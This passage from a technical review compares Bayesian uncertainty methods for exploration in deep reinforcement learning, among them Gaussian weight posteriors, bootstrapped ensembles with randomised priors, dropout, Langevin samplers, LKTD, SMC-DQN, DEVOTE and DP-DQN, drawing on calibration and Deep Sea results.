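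The Bayesian last layer avoids this delay because its posterior has a closed form. It was also probably the best method on the wheel bandit, a synthetic task that requires exploration. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2, while another gives 50 in a rare outer region of the input space. Ordinary networks tended to settle on the safe action. HiLoFi later extended closed-form updates to the hidden layers, and its good bandit results are consistent with slow convergence being a large part of the problem.

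The comparison also shows that testing calibration on an agent's own data can miss a poor approximation. If the approximation leads the agent to choose one inferior action repeatedly, its posterior becomes accurate for that action and stays near the prior for the others. The exact posterior would do the same given the same data, so the two agree closely even though the agent's regret keeps growing.

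### Whether the right ranking is enough

One reply to these criticisms is that an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. The success of the variational diagonal Gaussian in the linear bandits supports this. An agent that has found the best action also loses nothing by being wrong about the exact values of the others.

Underestimating uncertainty can change which action an agent tries, even when the estimates still rank the actions correctly by uncertainty. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and action B has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding one standard deviation to each value gives upper bounds of 5.5 for A and 6 for B, so an agent that picks the highest bound tries B. If both standard deviations are four times too small, the bounds are about 5.1 and 4.5, and the agent chooses A even though B is still the more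 uncertain action.

Scale also affects learning in a Kalman filter, where a variance that is too small makes each target move the estimate too little.

A constant error in scale is fairly easy to fix, because the user can multiply all the variances by one tuned number. EVE's exploration scale and the posterior temperature both do this. A wrong ranking is harder to fix. In the two-feature example, the diagonal Gaussian gives the tried and untried actions equal variance, and multiplying both by the same number leaves them equal. The reply therefore applies to a posterior with the wrong overall width, but not to one that no longer distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar actions.

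### Calibration in the Gaussian-weight papers

Direct checks of the uncertainty are uncommon in this literature, and they test different properties.

| Work | Check on the uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geist and Pietquin, KTD | Choose actions by standard deviation alone | Faster learning than with random actions |
| Arnaoutis and colleagues, generalised Kalman filter | Compare the posterior with the known solution of the spring problem | Did not always include the true weight |
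| Nguyen and Goulet, TAGI | Calibration error on images, not action values | 0.046 to 0.143, depending on network size |
| Schmitt and colleagues, EVE | Compare standard deviations with visit counts | Uncertainty generally fell with visits |

The spring problem is the only value-learning task in which a posterior was checked against a known answer, and that check was on the weights of a small linear model. The main results for KOVA, BDQN, Variational DQN and BBQ-Networks are rewards, game scores or success rates, which depend on the quality of both the uncertainty estimates and the learning rule. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested calibration in deep reinforcement learning, but for a method that does not place a Gaussian over the weights.

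Deep Sea would allow a direct test, because its optimal action values are easy to compute. A researcher could train each method with many seeds, record how often the 90% intervals contain those values, and report the result separately for cells the agent has visited often, rarely and never. With replay, counting the same stored transitions repeatedly can make the intervals too narrow even if the Gaussian has the right shape.

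## Ensembles, dropout and sampled posteriors compared with a Gaussian

A single Gaussian describes one region of weight space, but quite different sets of weights can fit the same data. Suppose one action is worth w² and another is worth w, and the agent has seen many targets of 4 for the first and none for the second. With a prior centred on 0, w is then close to 2 or close to −2, with equal probability. If a third action is worth 1, the untried action beats it half the time. A narrow Gaussian around 2 makes the agent certain that the untried action is better than the third, and one around −2 makes it certain that it is worse. A wide Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 gives the untried action a 31% chance of being better, but most of its probability lies on weights that the data rule out.

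Ensembles and sampling methods keep several sets of weights, which can lie near different solutions, and they assume no particular shape for the posterior. However, they need more memory or computation, and a few samples approximate a distribution only roughly.

### Bootstrapped DQN and randomised priors

Bootstrapped DQN trains K Q-networks side by side. Each has its own random starting weights, its own target network and usually its own random subset of the transitions. The agent picks one network at the start of each episode and acts greedily on its Q-values until the episode ends. The disagreement between the networks represents the uncertainty.

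If all the networks train on the same unrewarded transitions, they can come to agree about states that none of them has seen. Randomised prior functions counteract this. Each member k gets an additional network pₖ with random weights that never change, and its action value is the sum of pₖ and a trainable network fₖ. Training minimises

(r + γ max (fₖ + pₖ)(s′, a′) − (fₖ + pₖ)(s, a))²

Where there are data, fₖ learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere, much of pₖ remains, and it differs from member to member.

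Randomised priors can give exact posterior samples for a linear model with fixed targets, if the targets include the right amount of random noise, held fixed during training, and an L2 penalty pulls fₖ towards zero. The calculation is then the same as in RLSVI, with pₖ as the draw from the prior. This argument does not carry over to deep networks, and *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026) notes that randomised priors lack a theoretical motivation as Bayesian priors for such networks.

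An ensemble of 20 with priors stores 60 networks, because each member needs a trainable network, a target network and a prior network. For a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid, Vashishtha counted 486,120 stored parameters, compared with 16,204 for DQN. Each environment step took 1.05 milliseconds, compared with 0.38 for DQN. Members can share the lower layers and differ only in their output heads. In *Fast Value Tracking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shih and Liang (2024) measured 2.3 milliseconds per update with ten heads, compared with 1.8 for DQN.

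A small ensemble may also lack the value function that the agent needs. In the earlier Deep Sea example with a shared weight, one sampled value function in 20 leads to the treasure. Ten functions drawn before training have a 40% chance of including at least one of these, and 20 functions have a 64% chance. An agent with a Gaussian can draw a new function for every episode, whereas the members of an ensemble change only through training.

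Being able to represent several solutions has not given ensembles a clear advantage on the standard exploration tests. EVE, which uses one diagonal Gaussian, scored almost the same as a 20-network ensemble on bsuite.

### Why dropout's spread need not shrink

Practitioners normally turn dropout off once training ends. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and using the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. They justified this as a form of variational inference. An agent with a dropout Q-network draws a random set of active units and acts greedily on the resulting values, keeping the same set for one step or a whole episode. The network stores no more weights than DQN, and each sample takes one forward pass.

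The main objection is that the scatter need not fall as data accumulate. Suppose that in the two-feature example dropout removes each feature with probability ½ and doubles the features that remain. The value at (1, 1) then has mean w₁ + w₂ and variance w₁² + w₂². If every target there is 1, the expected squared error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²

This is smallest when both weights are 1/3, which gives a variance of 2/9, or about 0.22, at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variance does not depend on the number of targets, so the agent is as uncertain after 10,000 targets as after one. It does depend on the size of the value. With targets of 10 it would be 100 times as large, and with targets of 0 it would be zero after a single observation.

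A lower dropout rate reduces the scatter. At 5%, the variance in the example would be about 0.025. A deep network can also reduce the scatter by spreading a value over many redundant units. The scatter may therefore shrink during training, but its size depends on the dropout rate and the network's solution, and need not match the amount of evidence.

All the patterns also share one set of weights, so dropout cannot represent separate solutions as freely as independently trained networks can.

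### Langevin sampling

Langevin methods turn training itself into a sampler by adding noise to each gradient step:

θ ← θ − (ε/2) ∇U(θ) + √ε · z

Here U is the negative log posterior, ε is the step size and z is a vector of standard Gaussian draws. The gradient moves the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them from settling there. If the steps are small and the chain runs long enough, the weights it visits are approximately draws from the posterior. When the gradients come from random batches, the method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

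Langevin DQN, by Vikranth Dwaracherla and Benjamin Van Roy, adds such noise to DQN's updates. Haque Ishfaq and colleagues later used Langevin Monte Carlo for exploration and proved a regret bound for linear features. A single chain needs about as much memory and computation per step as DQN.

The samples reflect the correlations between weights, although the algorithm never stores a covariance. In the two-feature example with one target at (1, 1), a long run with small steps produces weights with variances of 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3. But the chain moves slowly in the directions that matter most for exploration. After 100 targets at (1, 1), the loss is 201 times as steep along the sum of the weights as along their difference, so the step size has to be small. With ε = 0.002, the sampled value at (1, 1) loses most of its correlation with its earlier value in about five steps, but the value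 at the untried input (1, −1) takes about 1,000.

An agent that acts on the current weights can benefit from this slowness because it keeps to one plan for many steps, but it can also be stuck with a poor plan for just as long. Running several chains in parallel gives more variety but takes as much memory and computation as an ensemble. Van der Vaart observes that such sampling approaches often do not outperform simple ensembles and are harder to implement and tune.

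### Langevinized Kalman Temporal Differences

Langevinized Kalman Temporal Differences (LKTD), the method of Shih and Liang, keeps the state-space model of KTD but replaces the covariance matrix with samples. As in KTD, the reward is a noisy measurement of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′). LKTD splits the observation noise into two parts, with an auxiliary variable ξ between them:

ξ = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) + noise with variance ασ²

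r = ξ + noise with variance (1 − α)σ²

The reward depends linearly on ξ, so a Kalman update of ξ does not require linearising the network. For each batch, LKTD repeats the following steps five times:

1. The weights take a Langevin step that moves the network's predictions towards ξ and includes the gradient of the log prior.
2. ξ takes a noisy step towards the network's predictions.
3. A Kalman update corrects ξ with the observed rewards.

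The Kalman gain changes only ξ, so the algorithm stores no weight covariance and its computation grows linearly with the number of weights, while KOVA's grows with the square. With the default α = 0.9, ξ averages 90% reward and 10% prediction, so the weights follow almost the same path as in plain SGLD.

Shih and Liang also prove a bound on the distance between the sampled distribution and its target. Part of it grows with the number of steps, so the bound is useful only if the step size and the gradient noise are small enough for the length of the run.

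Their main experiment is one of the few direct tests of coverage for action values. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each step gives a reward with mean −1 and variance 0.01. In most cells, moving north and moving east are equally good. The researchers estimated the correct action values by simulation and ran each method 100 times. The table gives results for moving east. The first three methods are samplers, and SGHMC is a variant of SGLD that adds momentum. QR-DQN is a distributional method.

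| Method | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width | Milliseconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKTD | 0.00020 | 94.6% | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| SGLD | 0.00019 | 94.6% | 0.33 | 7.2 |
| SGHMC | 0.00016 | 94.7% | 0.33 | 7.5 |
| QR-DQN | 0.0064 | 85.7% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| DQN | 0.109 | 41.1% | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.112 | 38.0% | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| KOVA | 0.0058 | 24.1% | 0.05 | 44.2 |

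Doubling the width of both hidden layers raised KOVA's time to 251 milliseconds and LKTD's to 7.4. The samplers also estimated the values far more accurately than the other methods. But plain SGLD did as well as LKTD, so the benefit came from sampling, not the Kalman step.

For every method, Shih and Liang built the intervals from the last 3,000 updates of the weights, not from KOVA's covariance matrix or the disagreement between the bootstrapped heads. The coverage figures therefore do not show that samples beat a Gaussian. KOVA's coverage was 24% because its mean weights had almost stopped moving before the estimates were right. Intervals built from its covariance might have been better or worse.

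Even LKTD's intervals do not behave quite like those of a posterior. The user sets a pseudo-population size N, the assumed number of observations. The variance at well-visited inputs should be proportional to 1/N, so quadrupling N should halve the intervals' width there, but raising N from 2,500 to 10,000 narrowed them by only 11%. Much of the width probably came from other sources, such as random batches and changing policies.

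The average coverage also seems to combine intervals that were too wide in some states with intervals that were too narrow in others. LKTD's typical error was about 0.014, while its intervals extended about 0.16 to either side on average, wide enough to cover almost every state. About 5% of the states still fell outside their intervals, so those intervals were probably much narrower than average.

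The task was also favourable, because the assumed noise variance exactly matched that of the rewards. The coverage figures leave out the two inferior directions, for which the agents had little data, although an exploring agent depends on its uncertainty about such actions.

LKTD's samples represented more than one solution. In most cells, the greedy action was north in some sampled networks and east in others, while DQN kept to one of the two. But all the agents explored epsilon-greedily, so the differences between samples did not guide exploration. On four standard control tasks, with 100 runs each, LKTD earned more reward than DQN and slightly more than QR-DQN. Shih and Liang did not test it on Deep Sea.

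### Bayesian ensembles

Sequential Monte Carlo trains an ensemble so that its members approximate draws from the posterior. Van der Vaart uses it in SMC-DQN, which handles each new batch of transitions as follows:

1. It gives each network a weight according to how well that network predicts the new targets.
2. It may replace networks that have low weights with copies of better ones.
3. It moves every network with a Langevin-type sampler, which makes the copies differ again.

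Taking the new data into account all at once could leave one network with nearly all the weight. The algorithm therefore raises the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1 in small steps, and repeats the procedure at each step.

Suppose four networks for Q = w² have w = −1.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 2.1, and a target of 4 arrives with noise variance 1. If the likelihood is applied at full power, the networks at −1.9 and 2.1 each get about half of the importance weight, so the sample keeps both solutions. The effective sample size, which measures how many networks still count, falls from 4 to 2. If the likelihood is raised to the power 0.1 instead, the effective sample size is about 3.6, which gives the sampler time to move the other two networks towards better values.

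SMC-DQN also handles changes to the target networks differently from bootstrapped DQN. New target networks change the targets and therefore the posterior, so SMC-DQN moves its ensemble gradually from the old posterior to the new one. Each network learns from a mixture of all members' targets, whereas each member of bootstrapped DQN uses only its own.

Van der Vaart compared ensembles of ten networks on four bsuite tasks, with ten seeds for the two versions of Deep Sea and five for the others. SMC-DQN did better than bootstrapped DQN without priors on all four. It performed about as well as bootstrapped DQN with priors on a 30 × 30 Deep Sea grid, and much better on a task in which the agent has to swing up a pole. The bootstrapped agents learned no useful policy on that task, even with larger priors. On Deep Sea, the spread of SMC-DQN's action values stayed high in unvisited states.

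Ten independent chains using only the Langevin-type sampler found no reward on Deep Sea. Van der Vaart concludes that the sampler alone cannot keep the networks diverse enough. But this version also used separate targets for each network, so the change of sampler may not be the only cause. When the algorithm skipped the gradual transition to new targets, it still found the treasure, but later and less reliably.

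SMC-DQN takes much longer per update than ordinary training, since every new batch and every change of targets requires many sampling steps for all ten networks. The experiments compared performance after equal numbers of episodes, not equal amounts of computation. The dissertation concludes that these agents explore in a directed way, but not always more efficiently than standard ensembles. That conclusion is consistent with its later work on the cold posterior effect, in which ten point estimates outperformed ten posterior samples.

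Van der Vaart also studied whether Bayesian updates with bootstrapped targets converge. The dissertation unifies several existing algorithms as "epistemic Bellman operators", which map one distribution over value functions to the next. It proves, for a simplified setting but not for deep networks, that these operators are contractions, meaning that each application brings any two distributions closer together.

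### DEVOTE: priors on functions

A randomised prior is usually a network with random weights, which gives the user little control over the functions it produces. DEVOTE, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues published in September 2026, instead specifies how the functions should behave. It builds on epistemic neural networks, a framework in which a network receives a random index z as an extra input and each z selects a different function. For an ensemble, z is the member's number. A diagonal Gaussian over the weights also fits the framework, where the weights are w = m + τz and the random draws z are the index.

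DEVOTE's prior g is a sum of 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. It approximates a Gaussian process in which the correlation between the values at x and x′ is

exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly knowledge about one input stops applying to others as they get farther away. Networks with random weights gave nearly straight lines over the range of the one-dimensional test. Fitting such a line to two clusters of data also determines its values between them, so the uncertainty in the gap disappears, whereas with the cosine prior it remained.

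Ordinary training with a prior mixes this random function into the reward. Written out, the TD loss trains the network on a reward of r + γg(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z), and the last two terms act as noise. DEVOTE learns three separate quantities instead:

- The base value b(s, a) learns from the reward alone, with targets r + γb(s′, a′).
- The corrector c(s, a, z) learns to equal −g(s, a, z) at the visited states and actions, so |c + g| measures how unfamiliar an input is.
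- The future novelty u(s, a, z) has targets γ(|c + g| + u), evaluated at the next state and action.

One policy maximises b. A second policy collects all the data and maximises b + |c + g| + u, averaged over z, with b rescaled to a comparable size. The corrector receives no rewards, so local uncertainty depends only on where the agent has been, as it does in a linear Gaussian model with fixed noise.

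Taking absolute values prevents a residual of +1 in one state from cancelling a residual of −1 in another. But DEVOTE then adds up quantities that behave like standard deviations, a practice the uncertainty Bellman equation was meant to correct. In the earlier example of one reward against ten smaller ones, the two totals are equally uncertain, yet the sum of average absolute errors is 3.2 times as large for the ten. DEVOTE's sum is a useful bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, but it is not the standard deviation of the action value.

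The unfamiliar region changes as the agent explores, and networks can lose their ability to adapt to such changes. DEVOTE therefore moves the weights of u and of the exploring policy halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps.

In tests without rewards, with five seeds per task, DEVOTE visited more of a spiral maze and of a simulated cheetah's range of velocities than four other methods, and it matched the best of them on a 50 × 50 Deep Sea grid. It also earned the highest return on two tasks that give a large reward only at the goal, one with a walking robot and one with a robot arm. A Thompson sampling ensemble with random-network priors did well in the spiral maze but helped little in the cheetah and Deep Sea tests. The researchers chose DEVOTE's length scale separately for each task from four candidates, which gave it some advantage over methods with shared settings.

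The uncertainty estimates were tested on eight regression datasets, each with the middle third of the data along one input left out. The detection score below is the probability that a badly predicted input from the gap gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar input, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of uncertainty | Detection score | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
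| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine priors detected unfamiliar inputs best, but the plain ensemble predicted the size of the errors better. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may matter more for exploration. In a separate test with fixed policies, learning the reward and the uncertainty separately improved both measures for action values on a cart-pole task, though not for every length scale on the cheetah. None of these experiments included a Gaussian over the weights.

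### DP-DQN: a prior on the data

DP-DQN, which Vashishtha published in October 2026, places its prior on the process that generates transitions. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over probability distributions. Each posterior draw randomly reweights the observed transitions and mixes in invented ones. Training a network on this mixture gives one sampled value function.

Random reweighting alone is the Bayesian bootstrap. If an action has given rewards of 0 and 1, the random weights produce mean rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. If it has given only zeros, every reweighting produces a mean of 0, which gives the agent no reason to explore further. The invented transitions are meant to solve this problem.

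On a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid, each episode proceeds as follows:

1. The agent invents 50 transitions with random states, actions and next states, and with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. None of them ends the episode.
2. It takes ten gradient steps on batches that combine 64 stored transitions with the invented ones. The invented ones have an average share of 4/(4 + N) in the loss.
3. It freezes the network and acts greedily for the whole episode.

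In an exact posterior, N would be the number of stored transitions, and thousands of failures would soon outweigh the invented data. DP-DQN instead increases N at each gradient step by an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the TD errors relative to their running standard deviation. This keeps the agent exploring but departs from Bayes' rule. Each value function also starts from the previous weights and is trained for only a few steps, so successive value functions are not independent draws.

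Over ten seeds, DP-DQN solved the grid after an average of 602 episodes, while Bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks and 20 priors needed 5,210. DP-DQN stored as many parameters as DQN, and its total computing time was 5 seconds instead of 103. With a larger network, it solved a 50 × 50 grid in 1,925 episodes. The version without invented transitions never solved the 20 × 20 grid, and neither did DQN or BDQN.

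Vashishtha also compared the uncertainty of several methods on a ring-shaped dataset. The table gives uncertainty in nats, a unit of information, and the time needed to train ten models, or to train one and sample from it ten times.

| Method | Empty centre | Ring | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process prior | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
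| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |

Dropout distinguished the two regions, though less sharply than either ensemble. The large value for the Dirichlet process comes partly from the method itself, which generates artificial data points in the centre with a standard deviation of 1.5. The test had no reference posterior, so it shows which methods give higher uncertainty in the gap than outside it, but not which gives the right amount.

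### Do priors on weights fail at hard exploration?

Vashishtha criticizes priors on weights for two reasons. First, a user may know the range of the rewards but has no simple way to express that range as a distribution over thousands of weights. This is a fair point, and DEVOTE's prior on functions is meant to address a similar difficulty. Second, approximate posteriors over weights, including the Laplace approximation, lose their uncertainty in unvisited states and therefore perform poorly on hard exploration problems.

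The second criticism is too broad. EVE uses a diagonal Laplace-type Gaussian, and it reached the treasure in more than 70% of episodes on a 30 × 30 grid. SMC-DQN also has a prior over weights, and it learned to solve a grid of that size. The criticism fits BDQN much better, because BDQN has a Gaussian over only the last layer and rarely or never reached the treasure on a 20 × 20 grid.

DP-DQN's own tests suggest that optimism explains much of its success. When the invented rewards had mean 0 and variance 1, the agent never found the treasure on the 20 × 20 grid. When each invented reward was the largest of ten such draws, which averages 1.54, the agent solved the grid with every seed. In the standard version, invented rewards average 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of them would total 50, while a real episode yields at most about 1. A fairer test of where to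 place the prior would give BDQN or EVE equally optimistic values for unvisited states, or add the invented transitions to an ordinary DQN's training data, but Vashishtha did neither.

Zero-mean rewards were enough on an easier task, a six-state river in which the agent has to swim against the current. DP-DQN needed 27 episodes there, and DQN needed 44. Another result, on a ten-state chain, provides little evidence about exploration because the prior already favoured the correct action. The invented rewards averaged 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left.

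The wheel bandit results give the criticism more support, since the task has no bootstrapped targets. Over 1,500 steps and five seeds, regret was about 2,800 for the Dirichlet process prior, 4,300 for an ensemble with priors, 6,900 for an epsilon-greedy network and 9,600 for a Gaussian over the last layer. However, a Bayesian last layer was probably the best method on this task in the 2018 bandit comparison. The prior, the implementation or the length of the run may explain the difference.

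Deep Sea is also a lenient test for most of these methods. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observe that its encoding has a separate input for every cell, which makes almost any random prior a useful sign of novelty. The success of EVE and SMC-DQN there shows that an agent can explore using some posteriors over weights, but not that those posteriors would keep their uncertainty when the inputs are images.

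### Cost, exploration and calibration side by side

In the table, d is the number of weights in one Q-network and K is the number of networks or chains. Storage includes target networks but not the optimiser's variables. A dash means that the studies discussed above do not give the figure.

| Method | Numbers stored | Cost of one update relative to DQN | Hard exploration | Check on the uncertainty |
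|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2d | 1 | Deep Sea 20: never solved | — |
| KOVA | d² + 2d | 25 times on a small network | — | — |
| TAGI-DQN | 2d | About 3 times | — | Images only |
| EVE | 3d | One extra gradient pass | Deep Sea 30: treasure in over 70% of episodes | Falls with visits |
| BDQN | 2d and a matrix per action | Similar, with occasional matrix inversions | Deep Sea 20: treasure in 0 to 0.03% of episodes | — |
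| Variational DQN | 4d | Similar | Chain of 128 states solved | — |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors | 3Kd | K times | Deep Sea 20: solved after 5,210 episodes | Detection score of 0.75 in regression |
| Dropout DQN | 2d | Similar | — | Higher in a data gap, in regression |
| Langevin chains | 2Kd | About K times | Deep Sea 30: no reward with ten chains | 95% coverage in one maze |
| LKTD | d, and d per stored sample | 3.7 times | — | 95% coverage in one maze |
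| SMC-DQN | 2Kd | Well over K times | Deep Sea 30: level with bootstrapped DQN with priors | High in unvisited states |
| DEVOTE | — | — | Deep Sea 50: level with the best rival in coverage | Detection score of 0.84 in regression |
| DP-DQN | 2d | 1.8 times | Deep Sea 20: solved after 602 episodes | Higher in a data gap, in regression |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The Deep Sea experiments, for example, differ in grid size, network and definition of success. Vashishtha's small networks may have limited the performance of the ensemble as well as BDQN.

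None of these studies compares a Kalman filter, a diagonal Gaussian, an ensemble, dropout and a Langevin sampler with the same network, the same targets and the same rule for choosing actions. Schmitt and colleagues compared a Gaussian over all the weights with an ensemble on exploration, but did not measure coverage. Shih and Liang measured coverage for KOVA and a bootstrapped ensemble, but they calculated it from the movement of the weights, not from the covariance or the ensemble's disagreement. Comparisons at equal computing time are also missing. An ensemble of 20 networks may explore as well as EVE per episode, but the same computation would let a single network train for many more steps.
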